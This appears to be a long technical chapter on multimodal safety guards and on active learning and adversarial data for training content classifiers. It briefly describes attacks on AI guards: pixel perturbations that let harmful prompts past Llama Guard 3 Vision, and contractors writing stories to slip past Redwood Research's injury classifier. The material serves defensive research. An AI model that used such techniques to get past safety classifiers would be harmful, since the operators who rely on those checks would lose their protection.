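1. Judge an image alone, such as a photo posted to a public gallery.
2. Judge a text and an image together, such as a user's question about an uploaded photo.
3. Judge a model's answer about an image.

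A guard can work well on one type of content and be nearly useless on another. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard from Meta that treats a chatbot's attempt to identify a real person from a photo as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong. The photo may be an ordinary portrait, so a guard that judged only the image would have nothing to flag.

### Harm that neither part contains

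Text and an image can each be harmless alone but harmful together. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives a hateful example, the text "Love the way you smell today" with a picture of a skunk. The same text would be a compliment under a picture of roses. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give a more serious example, the text "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Swapping the two texts would make both pairs harmless.

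| Picture | "Love the way you smell today" | "I want to fly" |
|---|---|---|
| A skunk | Unsafe | Safe |
| A person on a rooftop | Safe | Unsafe |

Suppose two pictures and two texts form four pairs, and each picture and each text appears in one safe pair and one unsafe pair. A guard that scores the picture and the text separately, adds the scores and flags sums above a threshold t can't classify all four pairs correctly. The sums for the two unsafe pairs would have to total more than 2t and those for the two safe pairs at most 2t, but both totals add up the same four scores. Flagging a pair whenever either part scores high fails too, because any high-scoring part also appears in a safe pair, which would then be flagged. To classify all four pairs correctly, the guard has to process the picture and the text jointly.

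*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) tests whether a classifier can judge an image and its text together. Where possible, it pairs hateful memes with "benign confounders", versions in which a minimal replacement of the image or the text makes the meme harmless. For example, the word "blast" evokes a racist stereotype about explosions when it appears with a picture of a man in traditional dress, but means a good time when it appears with a picture of friends at a concert. A guard that reads only the text gives both versions the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that in the original evaluation sets, 40% of the items are hateful only when image and text are combined, 10% have an image or text that is hateful on its own, 40% are benign confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

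Labeling rules for training data can exclude such cases. *Shieldstral* labels a combination unsafe only if at least one part is unsafe on its own, so it would label the skunk meme safe.

### How developers build these guards

Most of these guards start from a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and the language model processes these along with the text tokens. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a safety taxonomy, much as they would for a text guard.

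In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a guard that judges images alone. It returns a rating, one of nine categories and a written rationale. The categories separate nudity from sexual content and include disasters, which text taxonomies rarely cover. To teach the model to use the policy, they took some unsafe images, changed the policy to allow the violated category and relabelled the images "safe".

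Llama Guard 3 Vision checks a prompt with one image, or a model's answer to such a prompt, for 13 categories of unsafe content. In Meta's own test it caught 91.6% of unsafe answers but only 62.3% of unsafe prompts, and its false positive rate was also higher on prompts (5.2% against 1.6%). Chi and colleagues attribute the weaker results on prompts to ambiguity. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, the prompt doesn't show which object the user means, but the answer usually does.

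Images also give an attacker more ways to get past a guard, because software can adjust every pixel slightly. With full access to the guard's weights, Chi and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, and the share of harmful prompts that the guard passed rose from 21% to 70%. When the guard judged answers, the share of harmful ones it passed rose only from 6% to 22%, which is a reason for operators worried about tampering to check answers as well as prompts.

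Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, but it scored well below newer guards in other developers' tests. In *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 4's F1 on prompts averaged 62.8 for text and 38.8 for images.

#### ShieldGemma 2 and text inside pictures

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter Google model that judges only images. The model receives one image and one policy and answers "Yes" or "No". Its default policies cover sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content. The paper's scope excludes conversations that mix text and images, and harm that arises from text within an image.

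*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 44 selected images whose safety depended mainly on embedded words. Of the 25 unsafe images, ShieldGemma 2 caught 84% and LlavaGuard 56%. But ShieldGemma 2's precision was 60%, which implies that it also flagged 14 of the 19 safe images (74%), so it hardly separated the two groups.

The KidsNanny system uses character recognition to extract the words in an image, then passes them, with the names of detected objects, to a language model that never receives the picture. In testing, it caught all 25 unsafe images and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. The process took 120 milliseconds, compared with 1,136 for ShieldGemma 2. However, the company tested its own proprietary product on a very small sample, and nobody has independently verified the results. The design also loses visual details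 that the object names leave out, such as the fact that a detected person is on a rooftop.

#### Sound and video

Transcribing speech causes a similar loss. A transcript of "I know where you live" is the same whether the speaker is offering a lift or making a threat. Zhu, Liu and colleagues make this objection to guards that transcribe audio first, and a related one to guards that treat video as separate images. A guard that averages its scores for the frames gives a video the same score whether it plays forwards or backwards. A clip of someone leaving a bag in a station could then get the same score as a clip of someone collecting it.

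OmniGuard, released in December 2025, and GuardReasoner-Omni, released in February 2026, each cover text, images, video and audio in one model. Both come in versions with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. OmniGuard produces a verdict, the violated categories and a critique that explains the decision. Larger models, given the correct labels, wrote the critiques it trained on. GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning before it gives verdicts on the prompt and the answer. Training penalized long reasoning only when both verdicts were right, so that the model would still work through hard cases.

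Training with critiques seems to help a little. Zhu, Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OmniGuard on labels alone, and the version trained with critiques had an F1 between 1.2 and 2.1 points higher in each of the four media. On combined media, training with critiques improved the original model on all three tests, while label-only training made it worse on two. However, they report only accuracy on those three tests, as they do for test sets that contain only unsafe examples. On such a set accuracy is the same as recall, so the gain could have come with more false alarms.

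GuardReasoner-Omni's larger version averaged an F1 of 82.0 on text prompts, 92.4 on images, 81.2 on video and 86.0 on audio. The image score is inflated because four of the five datasets used to test it also supplied training examples. On audio, the guard scored 100 or just under on two sets of harmful requests, but only 45.4 on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech. A general model without guard training did about as well on the two request sets. OmniGuard scored 43.7 on the English part of MuTox. Both guards may be recognizing requests that would be just as harmful in writing, which is easier than judging how people speak to each other.

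### SingGuard's image results

In June 2026, *SingGuard* reported results for many guards on images alone, broken down by type of content. The table shows F1 scores for seven models. GuardReasoner-VL is an earlier guard for text and images, and GPT-5.1 is a general model.

| Model | UnsafeBench (mixed harms) | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
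| SingGuard, 4B | 0.800 | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.578 | 0.873 | 0.659 | 0.916 | 0.671 | 0.991 | 0.781 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.615 | 0.672 | 0.660 |
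| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.432 | 0.828 | 0.650 | 0.0025 | 0.719 | 0.188 | 0.470 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 0.0025 on weapons almost certainly means that it classified nearly every picture of a weapon as safe. Meta warns that the model isn't meant to be an image safety classifier. Its "indiscriminate weapons" category covers answers that help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons, so a photo of a pistol on a table doesn't fall under it. In Meta's own test, the model's F1 for that category was 0.995, the highest of its 13 categories.

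The gap therefore seems to come from a difference in what the two developers count as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 Vision can evidently process images, because it scored 0.828 on pornography in the same test. LlavaGuard, whose taxonomy has a category for weapons and substance abuse, scored 0.916 on weapons. A more direct check would be to ask Llama Guard 3 Vision's underlying model whether each picture contains a weapon. If its answers were correct, the failure would come from the taxonomy the guard learned, not from its vision.

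Detecting hateful memes takes more than having the right category. The guard has to read the words in the picture, recognize the people or objects around them and identify the stereotype that connects them. LlavaGuard has a category for hate, humiliation and harassment, yet it scored 0.659, about what flagging every meme would score on a half-hateful set. The best open model scored 0.868, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.878. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.821 even though its developers exclude this kind of harm and none of its default policies mentions hate, so a guard's stated scope doesn't always predict its results.

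These are the SingGuard developers' own tests. They kept the official test examples out of training but trained on other parts of some of the same datasets, including UnsafeBench. The results for rival guards also depend heavily on how the tester runs them. Zhu, Wen and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified every image in UnsafeBench as safe, for an F1 of zero, compared with 43.2 in the SingGuard tests. ShieldGemma 2's F1 on UnsafeBench's sexual images was 64.2 in Google's test, which used a relabelled subset, and 76.7 in the test by Panchal and colleagues. Even the higher score is below the 78.6 that flagging every image would have achieved, because nearly two thirds of the images in that test were unsafe.

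### Why labels are harder to get

Labelling violent images can be more distressing than labelling text about violence, because people have to look at the violence rather than read a description of it. Developers can show the images in grey or blurred to reduce the distress, but blurring may hide the detail that decides the label. Many developers now have models do most of the labelling. Google used Gemini to label ShieldGemma 2's training images, mainly to save money and to adapt quickly to new policies. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models vote on the category of each example and found that people agreed with the result on more than 90% of a sample of 300.

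Models used to label this material sometimes refuse to process it. The model that wrote most of GuardReasoner-Omni's training explanations rejected some examples under its own safety policy, so the developers had to pass those to another model. A labelling model can also miss what a meme's image and text mean together, which is what the guard is supposed to learn.

In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, even to train a classifier to detect them. Panchal and colleagues, whose product is meant to protect children, state that they used none at any stage. A developer can instead train on separate signals, such as nudity and apparent age, but can't easily measure how well the guard recognizes sexual images of children, since high recall on adult pornography doesn't establish this.

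Examples that are unsafe only in combination are also scarce because the usual ways of searching for unsafe content miss them. To find real images for ShieldGemma 2, Google ran a text classifier on the captions of web images and kept those with a probability of violation above 0.1. This works for a picture with an explicit caption, but would discard a harmless picture, such as one of a skunk, that becomes unsafe only when paired with certain text. Pairing at random also finds few examples, because 1,000 harmless pictures and 1,000 harmless texts make a million pairs, of which hardly any would be harmful.

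Developers therefore tend to construct these examples. For its training data and benchmark, the SingGuard team started with a harmful intention and split the evidence for it between a picture and a text, so that each looked harmless alone. This method produces many examples easily, but they may resemble puzzles more than what real users send. Zhu, Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of public training data for combined media limits their own guard.

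### Little evidence on calibration

Several of these guards, including ShieldGemma 2, return a score, as text guards do. There is little published evidence on whether these scores are accurate probabilities for images, and even less for audio or video.

Google reports an average AUPRC of 89.1% for ShieldGemma 2, but AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank the images. Halving every score would leave AUPRC unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong. Chi and colleagues report precision, recall, F1 and false positive rates for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but no calibration error. Panchal and colleagues claim to have confirmed "calibration stability" because every guard they tested classified about 99% of a set of pictures without people as safe. That is a low false positive rate on easy images, but it doesn't show whether the scores match how often violations occur.

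When an operator adds images to a text system, the old threshold may no longer fit. Even within one test, Llama Guard 3 Vision's false positive rate was three times as high on prompts as on answers. Operators are safer choosing a separate threshold for each medium and task, using labelled examples from their own traffic.

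## Active learning: choosing which rare examples to label

Finding rare violations by random sampling requires many labels. In OpenAI's 2022 data, self-harm made up 0.09% of randomly drawn samples, so collecting 500 examples would take about 556,000 labels. When OpenAI used the current classifier to help choose samples, the share rose to 1.85%, which would reduce the number of labels to about 27,000. At 20 seconds per label, labeling time would fall from about 3,100 hours to about 150.

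In active learning, the current classifier helps choose what people label next. This may also make the labels more reliable. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a Google filter for offensive advertisements and report that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless.

### The labelling loop

Most versions of active learning repeat the same steps:

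1. Collect a small labelled set that includes some violations.
2. Train a classifier on all the labelled texts.
3. Use it to score a large pool of unlabelled texts.
4. Choose a batch of texts from the pool by some rule, known as a query strategy.
5. Have people label the batch, add it to the labelled set and return to step 2.

The developer stops when the budget runs out or when more labels no longer improve the classifier enough to justify their cost.

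Choosing one text at a time would make the best use of each label, but the developer would have to retrain the classifier after every one. Choosing texts in batches is faster, but a batch can be repetitive. The 100 texts that score closest to 0.5 might all be variants of one jailbreak prompt, and labelling a second variant would improve the classifier little. In *Discriminative Active Learning*, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) warn that a batch of very similar examples can be worse than a random one.

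#### OpenAI's three streams

Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of OpenAI's production traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with the latest classifier. They then chose texts to label through three parallel streams.

| Stream | Which texts it takes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any text in the sample | Keeps part of the data typical of real traffic |
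| High-scoring | Random texts that score above a threshold for some category | Finds likely violations |
| Uncertain | Texts that score closest to 0.5 for some category | Shows the classifier where the boundary lies |

Each stream can find mistakes that the others tend to miss. If the classifier gives "my knee is killing me" a violence score of 0.95, the high-scoring stream can pick it up and a labeller can correct it. If a real threat scores 0.02, only the random stream can find it.

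OpenAI then combined the streams and used metadata to reweight the texts, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its sample count. Markov and colleagues don't specify the metadata, but it could be the app that sent the text. If one app contributed 10,000 candidates and another 100, the smaller app would supply about 1% of the batch in a proportional draw and about 9% after reweighting, because the square roots are 100 and 10. This reduces the share of similar texts from one large app while still giving larger groups more space than small ones.

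### What active selection found at OpenAI

To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues ran the procedure twice, once with active selection and once with random sampling. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production samples, labelled about 2,000 of them and added these to the training set. The table shows the share of selected samples in each category. The last two columns show the estimated number of examples each method would find among 6,000 labelled samples, the approximate total for three rounds.

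| Category | Random | Active | Ratio | Found by random | Found by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 | 1,532 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 | 145 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 | 185 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 | 40 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 | 595 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 | 256 |
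| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 | 385 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 | 111 |

About 40% of the actively chosen samples had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active selection improved AUPRC more than random selection did in every category, measured on a validation set of about 5,500 production samples.

The gain in AUPRC is harder to measure than the gain in violations found. If the validation set was a random sample, it contained only about five examples of self-harm and one or two of threatening hate, so a single text could change the AUPRC for those categories a lot. If OpenAI enriched the set with violations, the AUPRC values don't apply to ordinary traffic.

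The experiment also tested the three streams together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The high-scoring stream would raise the share of violations even if the uncertain stream had no effect. Markov and colleagues describe their strategy as quite simple and say limited computing power kept them from trying to make batches more diverse.

Even with active selection, most violations in the pool remained unlabelled. A pool of 500,000 samples would contain about 450 examples of self-harm, and a batch of 2,000 would include about 37 of them at the rate found with active selection. Whether the other 400 or so matter depends on how similar they are to the 37 that were labelled.

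### The case for labelling near 0.5

Uncertainty sampling is based on the premises that a label is most informative when the answer is most in doubt, and that the classifier's score measures this doubt. If both are true, a developer should label the texts that score closest to 0.5.

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, makes the idea precise. For a score s, it is

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

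At s = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. It falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Other common measures pick the text with the least confident prediction or the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. With only two labels, all of these measures rank texts in the same order.

There is good evidence that active learning works when violations are fairly common. In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) adapted a method lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections. They simulated moderation on two datasets of online comments and counted how many texts, including those labelled for training, people would have to read to find 80% of the violations. On Wikipedia discussions, with about 8,000 training labels, people would have had to read an average of 47,106 texts when the training texts were chosen at random, 25,950 when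 they were the ones the classifier scored highest, and 21,144 when they were the ones it was most uncertain about.

Uncertainty sampling had its clearest advantage over labelling the highest-scoring texts in a category that made up 13.4% of comments. The highest-scoring texts in that category were mostly violations that the classifier already recognized, so labelling more of them taught it little. In categories with a prevalence of 1.7% and 0.2%, the two strategies behaved alike, because the classifier was uncertain at best that even the highest-scoring texts were violations. For violations as rare as those in OpenAI's traffic, choosing the texts with scores closest to 0.5 and choosing those with the highest scores may therefore select nearly the same texts at first.

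#### Confident mistakes

The premise about the score fails when the classifier is confident but wrong. Suppose a guard's only examples of religious hatred are about Muslims. It might give a hateful comment about Hindus a score of 0.03 because the comment shares few words with those examples. By the entropy formula, a label for this comment would provide only about 0.2 bits of information, but that calculation uses the guard's mistaken score. Neither the uncertain stream nor the high-scoring stream would include the comment, so the guard would probably make the same mistake after retraining.

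Active learning needs some violations to start with. Random sampling usually finds too few when violations are rare, so developers tend to search for them, which favours violations that resemble what they already had in mind. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) used active learning to sort prompts that attack language models into categories, with 100 to 200 labels per category. The team chose its starting examples by random sampling where possible, but for very rare categories it sometimes searched for prompts similar to a chosen text.

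The bias can be hard to notice. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful search term. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles that use it are heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives.

### When the starting examples miss part of a category

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning corrects a biased starting set. They compared random sampling with eight active strategies on two datasets where about 1% of the texts belonged to the target category. In every run, the classifier started with 100 labelled texts, half of them from the target category, and received 100 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 1,100. They ran each combination 25 times with different random seeds.

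The hate speech test used social media comments, and the target category was hatred directed at any religious group. In the biased version, all 50 starting examples of hate targeted Muslims. The test set had 47 hateful comments about Muslims and 63 about other religious groups, including Jews, Christians and atheists. In the news test, the target category was articles on world affairs or sports, but all the starting examples were about world affairs.

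The table shows the results with biased starting sets. Recall on the missing part is the share of hateful comments about other groups, or of sports articles, that the final classifier found.

| Strategy | How it chooses texts | Hate: recall on other groups | Hate: recall on Muslims | Hate: F1 | News: recall on sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% |
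| Least confidence | Score closest to 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% |
| BALD | Predictions vary most when parts of the network are switched off at random | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% |
| Core-Set | Farthest from any labelled or chosen text | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% |
| BADGE | Mix of uncertain and varied texts | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% |
| CAL | Similar to labelled texts but with different predictions | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% |
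| Discriminative (DAL) | Least like the labelled set | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | DAL, half from texts predicted hateful and half from the rest | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL on a pool with equal numbers of each prediction | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% |

The bias hardly mattered on news. Every active strategy found at least 86% of sports articles, apparently because they are easy to recognize once a few have labels. On hate speech, with least confidence sampling, the classifier found about one of the 63 comments about other groups, compared with about 11 with random sampling and about 35 with discriminative active learning.

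Most of this difference is not visible in F1 scores. Random sampling and DAL scored 0.13 and 0.16 on hate speech, and neither was significantly worse than the best score of 0.18. A developer who looked only at F1 could easily choose a classifier that misses five in six hateful comments about the other groups.

#### Why did uncertainty sampling do so badly?

Silcock and Löwe's explanation is that the classifier labelled hatred of other groups as harmless with high confidence, so least-confidence sampling rarely selected it for labelling. The selections partly support this. Comments targeting other groups made up 64% of the hateful comments in the pool, but only 39% of those selected by least-confidence sampling, compared with 93% of those selected by DAL.

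But the biased start can't be the whole explanation. Least confidence found about 27 hateful comments about other groups, while 1,000 random labels would be expected to find about 8, yet the classifier ended up with much lower recall on those groups than after random sampling. Its recall on hatred of Muslims was only 10%, even though it had 50 such examples from the start. When the starting examples covered all the religions, least confidence still led to a recall of only 5%.

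Least-confidence sampling selected about 930 harmless comments, many of them presumably close to the boundary between harmless and hateful. Training on these may have led the classifier to flag almost nothing. If so, a more varied starting set wouldn't be enough to make uncertainty sampling work on a category this difficult.

#### How much to conclude from two datasets

None of the classifiers detected hate speech well. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, and DAL's recall and F1 imply that only about one in ten of its flags was correct. Such a classifier could help find more examples to label, but it would work poorly as a guardrail.

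The bias mattered in one dataset but not the other. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the difference is how well the classifier separates the category from everything else, though two datasets are too few to confirm this. When the classifier assigned an unlabelled text to the category, it was right 50–60% of the time on news but only about 10% of the time on hate speech. A developer could estimate this accuracy after a round or two by labelling a random sample of the texts that the classifier flags. If most are false alarms, the scores probably aren't a good guide to what to label next.

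The starting sets were also more skewed than a keyword search would produce, since every example of hate concerned one religion. All the texts were in English, and none came from a chatbot. A larger classifier or labelling budget might change the ranking. Still, the test deliberately left out known groups and measured whether the classifier found them, which OpenAI's experiment didn't do.

### Discriminative active learning

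Discriminative active learning ignores whether a text seems unsafe. It looks for texts unlike anything that people have labelled so far. In Silcock and Löwe's version, each round works as follows:

1. Train the hate speech classifier on the labelled texts.
2. Represent every text by the list of numbers that enters the classifier's final layer.
3. Train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones. This needs no human work, because the developer already knows which texts have labels.
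4. Choose the five texts that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
5. Treat those five as labelled, train a new discriminator and choose five more. Repeat until there are 100.
6. Have people label the 100 texts, then retrain the hate speech classifier.

If the labelled set contains no comments about Hindus, the discriminator can learn that such comments come from the unlabelled pool. It will then choose some of them even if the hate speech classifier gives them all a score of 0.03. Choosing five at a time keeps the batch varied, because once a few comments about Hindus count as labelled, the next discriminator is less likely to choose more of them.

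A large discriminator network could memorize which texts have labels and then classify every other text as unlabelled with near certainty, which would make its ranking useless. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz therefore stop training when the discriminator classifies about 98% of its training texts correctly.

They also give a theoretical reason for the method. Let h be any rule that picks out some texts, let L(h) be the share of labelled texts that it picks, and let U(h) be the share of unlabelled texts that it picks. The distance between the two sets is

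d = 2 × max |L(h) − U(h)|,

where the maximum is over all the rules that the discriminator could learn. If comments about Hindus make up 3% of the pool and none of the labelled set, and the discriminator can learn to recognize them, then d is at least 0.06. A known result in learning theory limits a classifier's error on new data by a formula that includes this distance. Labelling the texts that most clearly distinguish the pool from the labelled set should therefore reduce one source of error.

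A new kind of text isn't necessarily unsafe, so when about 99% of the pool is harmless, a developer using DAL may pay to label many unusual but harmless texts. On news, DAL found 83 articles from the category and reached an F1 of 0.63, while least confidence found 219 and reached 0.73. The balanced versions were meant to fix this by choosing more texts that the classifier already predicted were in the category. On hate speech, those predictions were mostly wrong, and both versions found fewer of the missing examples than plain DAL.

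It's also unclear why DAL works as well as it does. Like DAL, Core-Set selects texts unlike the labelled ones without using the classifier's scores, but it did no better than random sampling on the missing groups. One difference is that Core-Set tends to select isolated, unusual texts, while DAL should select more from dense regions of the pool. Silcock and Löwe's experiments don't show whether this difference explains the results.

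DAL had no such advantage in its original tests. On two standard image datasets, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that it performed about as well as other leading methods, but that none of them clearly beat uncertainty sampling with fairly large batches. Those datasets have ten classes of about equal size, so the results are weak evidence of how DAL performs on rare content.

### Clustering the pool first

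An earlier way to avoid confident mistakes is to divide the pool into groups of similar texts and label some from each. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, use a separate language model to represent the texts, so that the classifier's own blind spots don't affect the groups. They start with ten clusters and measure the classifier's accuracy in each one, using a development set that already has labels. Clusters with more errors then get more of the next batch:

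labels for cluster i = N × (1 − Aᵢ) / Σ(1 − Aⱼ),

where N is the batch size and Aᵢ is the accuracy in cluster i. With three clusters, error rates of 5%, 15% and 30%, and a batch of 50, the clusters get 5, 15 and 30 labels. D-CALM then splits each cluster into as many smaller clusters as it has labels to spend and picks the most uncertain text from each.

Hassan and Alikhani tested D-CALM on eight datasets with 100 to 300 labels. With BERT, a widely used encoder, it had a higher F1 than plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons and than random sampling in 33. On a dataset of hate speech against eight kinds of target, one round of plain uncertainty sampling chose an average of more than 25 texts about Jews and fewer than five about people of colour. D-CALM chose roughly twice as many about people of colour.

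That dataset consisted entirely of hate speech, so D-CALM only had to balance the targets. The method would be much harder to use on real traffic. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 development texts contains five unsafe ones, and the guard misses all five. Its accuracy on the cluster is 99.5%, so D-CALM would assign the cluster almost no labels even though recall is zero. Hassan and Alikhani suggest replacing the error rate with the share of violations missed when that share matters more. But measuring it requires labelled violations in every cluster, and a developer with enough of those has already solved much of the problem of finding rare examples.

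### Active learning for language model guards

Google trained *ShieldGemma*, a language model guard, this way. Its developers had about 134,000 texts, most of them written by a language model, and chose 15,000 for people to label. They represented the texts with BERT, grouped them into clusters and used an earlier Gemma model to estimate the probability that each text broke a policy. They mostly chose texts with a probability near 0.5 and alternated between clusters to keep the selection varied. They also reserved 10% for texts on which the model was confident, in case it was wrong about them.

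That reserve takes little labeling effort and helps catch the classifier's confident mistakes, but it works less well when those mistakes are rare. If one in 1,000 texts that the classifier confidently rates harmless is actually a violation, a random sample of 1,500 of them would contain only one or two violations.

Little work on active learning for language model guards was published in 2025 or 2026, and the closest examples concern advertising. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a method with which Google reported cutting training data by a factor of up to 10,000 without losing performance. A language model first labels a large pool of texts, and clustering then finds the regions where its "yes" and "no" labels overlap. Experts label only texts from those regions, and Google retrains the model and repeats the process. This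 should be efficient when the model is roughly right about where the boundary lies. But if the model confidently labels a whole kind of violation as harmless, those texts won't fall in an overlapping region and the experts won't see them.

Kumar and colleagues start from advertisements that people have labelled offensive and link them to others with similar images or landing pages. The "offensive" label spreads along these links, and people then label borderline examples near the expanded set. The complete system served over 80% fewer offensive combinations of search query and advertisement than its predecessor at the same false positive rate, as measured by an automated judge. The new system also used a much larger model to label training data, so the result doesn't show how much the search method helped. Any search that starts from known examples can also miss violations that resemble none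 of them.

Kumar and colleagues also sample advertisements that existing filters had blocked. The same practice makes sense for guards, because a new guard trained only on conversations that the old guard allowed won't learn from the violations that the old one caught, and might start letting them through.

Language models can also label the chosen texts, as in *LLM on a Budget* (2025), or choose which texts to label, as in methods covered by the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025). Both save human work, but the model's blind spots can then affect the labels or the selection. When developers can't find examples of a violation, some write them instead.

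### Why the test set needs random examples

If a developer has paid to label 20,000 texts, any that were actively chosen are unsuitable to set aside for testing the classifier, because the classifier influenced which texts were labeled.

Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 100 unsafe ones. The guard gives 60 of them scores above 0.3 and the other 40 scores below 0.05. It flags everything above 0.5, which includes 45 of the unsafe outputs. If people label only outputs that score above 0.3, the measured recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The true recall is 45%, because there are 40 more unsafe outputs that nobody labelled.

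The false positive rate is wrong in the other direction. It makes the guard look worse than it would on ordinary traffic, because the safe outputs in this test set all scored above 0.3 and are the hardest for the guard to classify. Precision and F1 will be misleading too, because violations are far more common among the chosen texts than in traffic. ShieldGemma's test set has the same problem, since it consists of 4,500 of the 15,000 chosen texts and about 41% of them are violations. The published F1 scores on it therefore don't apply to any real stream of traffic.

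A developer can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the texts, if every text had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A text with a 1 in 100 chance, for example, counts as 100 texts. But if a strategy takes only the 2,000 texts with scores closest to 0.5, the rest have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for their absence. OpenAI's random stream avoids this problem because it can include any text in the traffic.

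The random stream requires many labels for rare categories. At OpenAI's rate, finding 100 self-harm examples to measure recall would take about 111,000 random labels. Yang and colleagues didn't need to collect more labels in their simulation because every comment already had one, but they note that a real project would have to estimate recall from a labelled random sample.

Sampling at random within ranges of scores takes fewer labels. Suppose that out of a million outputs, 10,000 score above 0.1 and 990,000 score below it. The developer labels one in ten of the higher-scoring outputs and one in 100 of the others, for a total of 10,900 labels. If people find 60 violations among the higher-scoring outputs and three among the rest, the estimated totals are 600 and 300. A guard with a threshold of 0.1 or more can therefore catch at most about two thirds of all violations.

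The estimate of 300 depends on only three texts. By chance, the developer could easily have found one or eight, and the highest possible recall would then have been 86% or 43%. A more precise estimate requires more labels on low-scoring outputs, nearly all of which will be harmless.

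## Training on examples that are made instead of found

Active learning can only select from texts that already exist. A new product has no traffic to select from, and OpenAI had very few examples of some categories even after several rounds of active learning, according to Markov and colleagues. In such cases, developers can have people write texts meant to fool the classifier, use a program to fill words into sentence templates, or prompt a language model to write the kinds of text they need.

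### People who try to fool the classifier

In an early case, the AI safety organization Redwood Research used a harmless stand-in for systems where a single failure could be catastrophic (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

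They started with about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly based on fan fiction, and then added examples from three attacks on the classifier:

- Contractors wrote stories containing an injury and could submit one once its score fell below 0.05.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier also passed.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

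People then labelled the results and judged only 46% of the contractors' first set, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites injurious. The figure for paraphrases is low partly because paraphrases that no longer described an injury were more likely to get past the classifier. Copying the original story's label to each new version would have trained the classifier on many wrong labels.

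The training made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Every version trained on the same number of snippets, so the improvement came from the kind of examples, not their number.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled stories that fooled the original classifier, a remark implied that a character had lost a hand. The worst story that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, so the contractors' examples partly reflected how contractors tended to write.

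On ordinary stories, the extra training made no measurable difference, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The threshold was only about 0.002, which left little room for improvement. At that threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the generator could try another sentence, but a guard that screens users' questions can't replace a rejected question with a new one.

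### Templates and generated text at OpenAI

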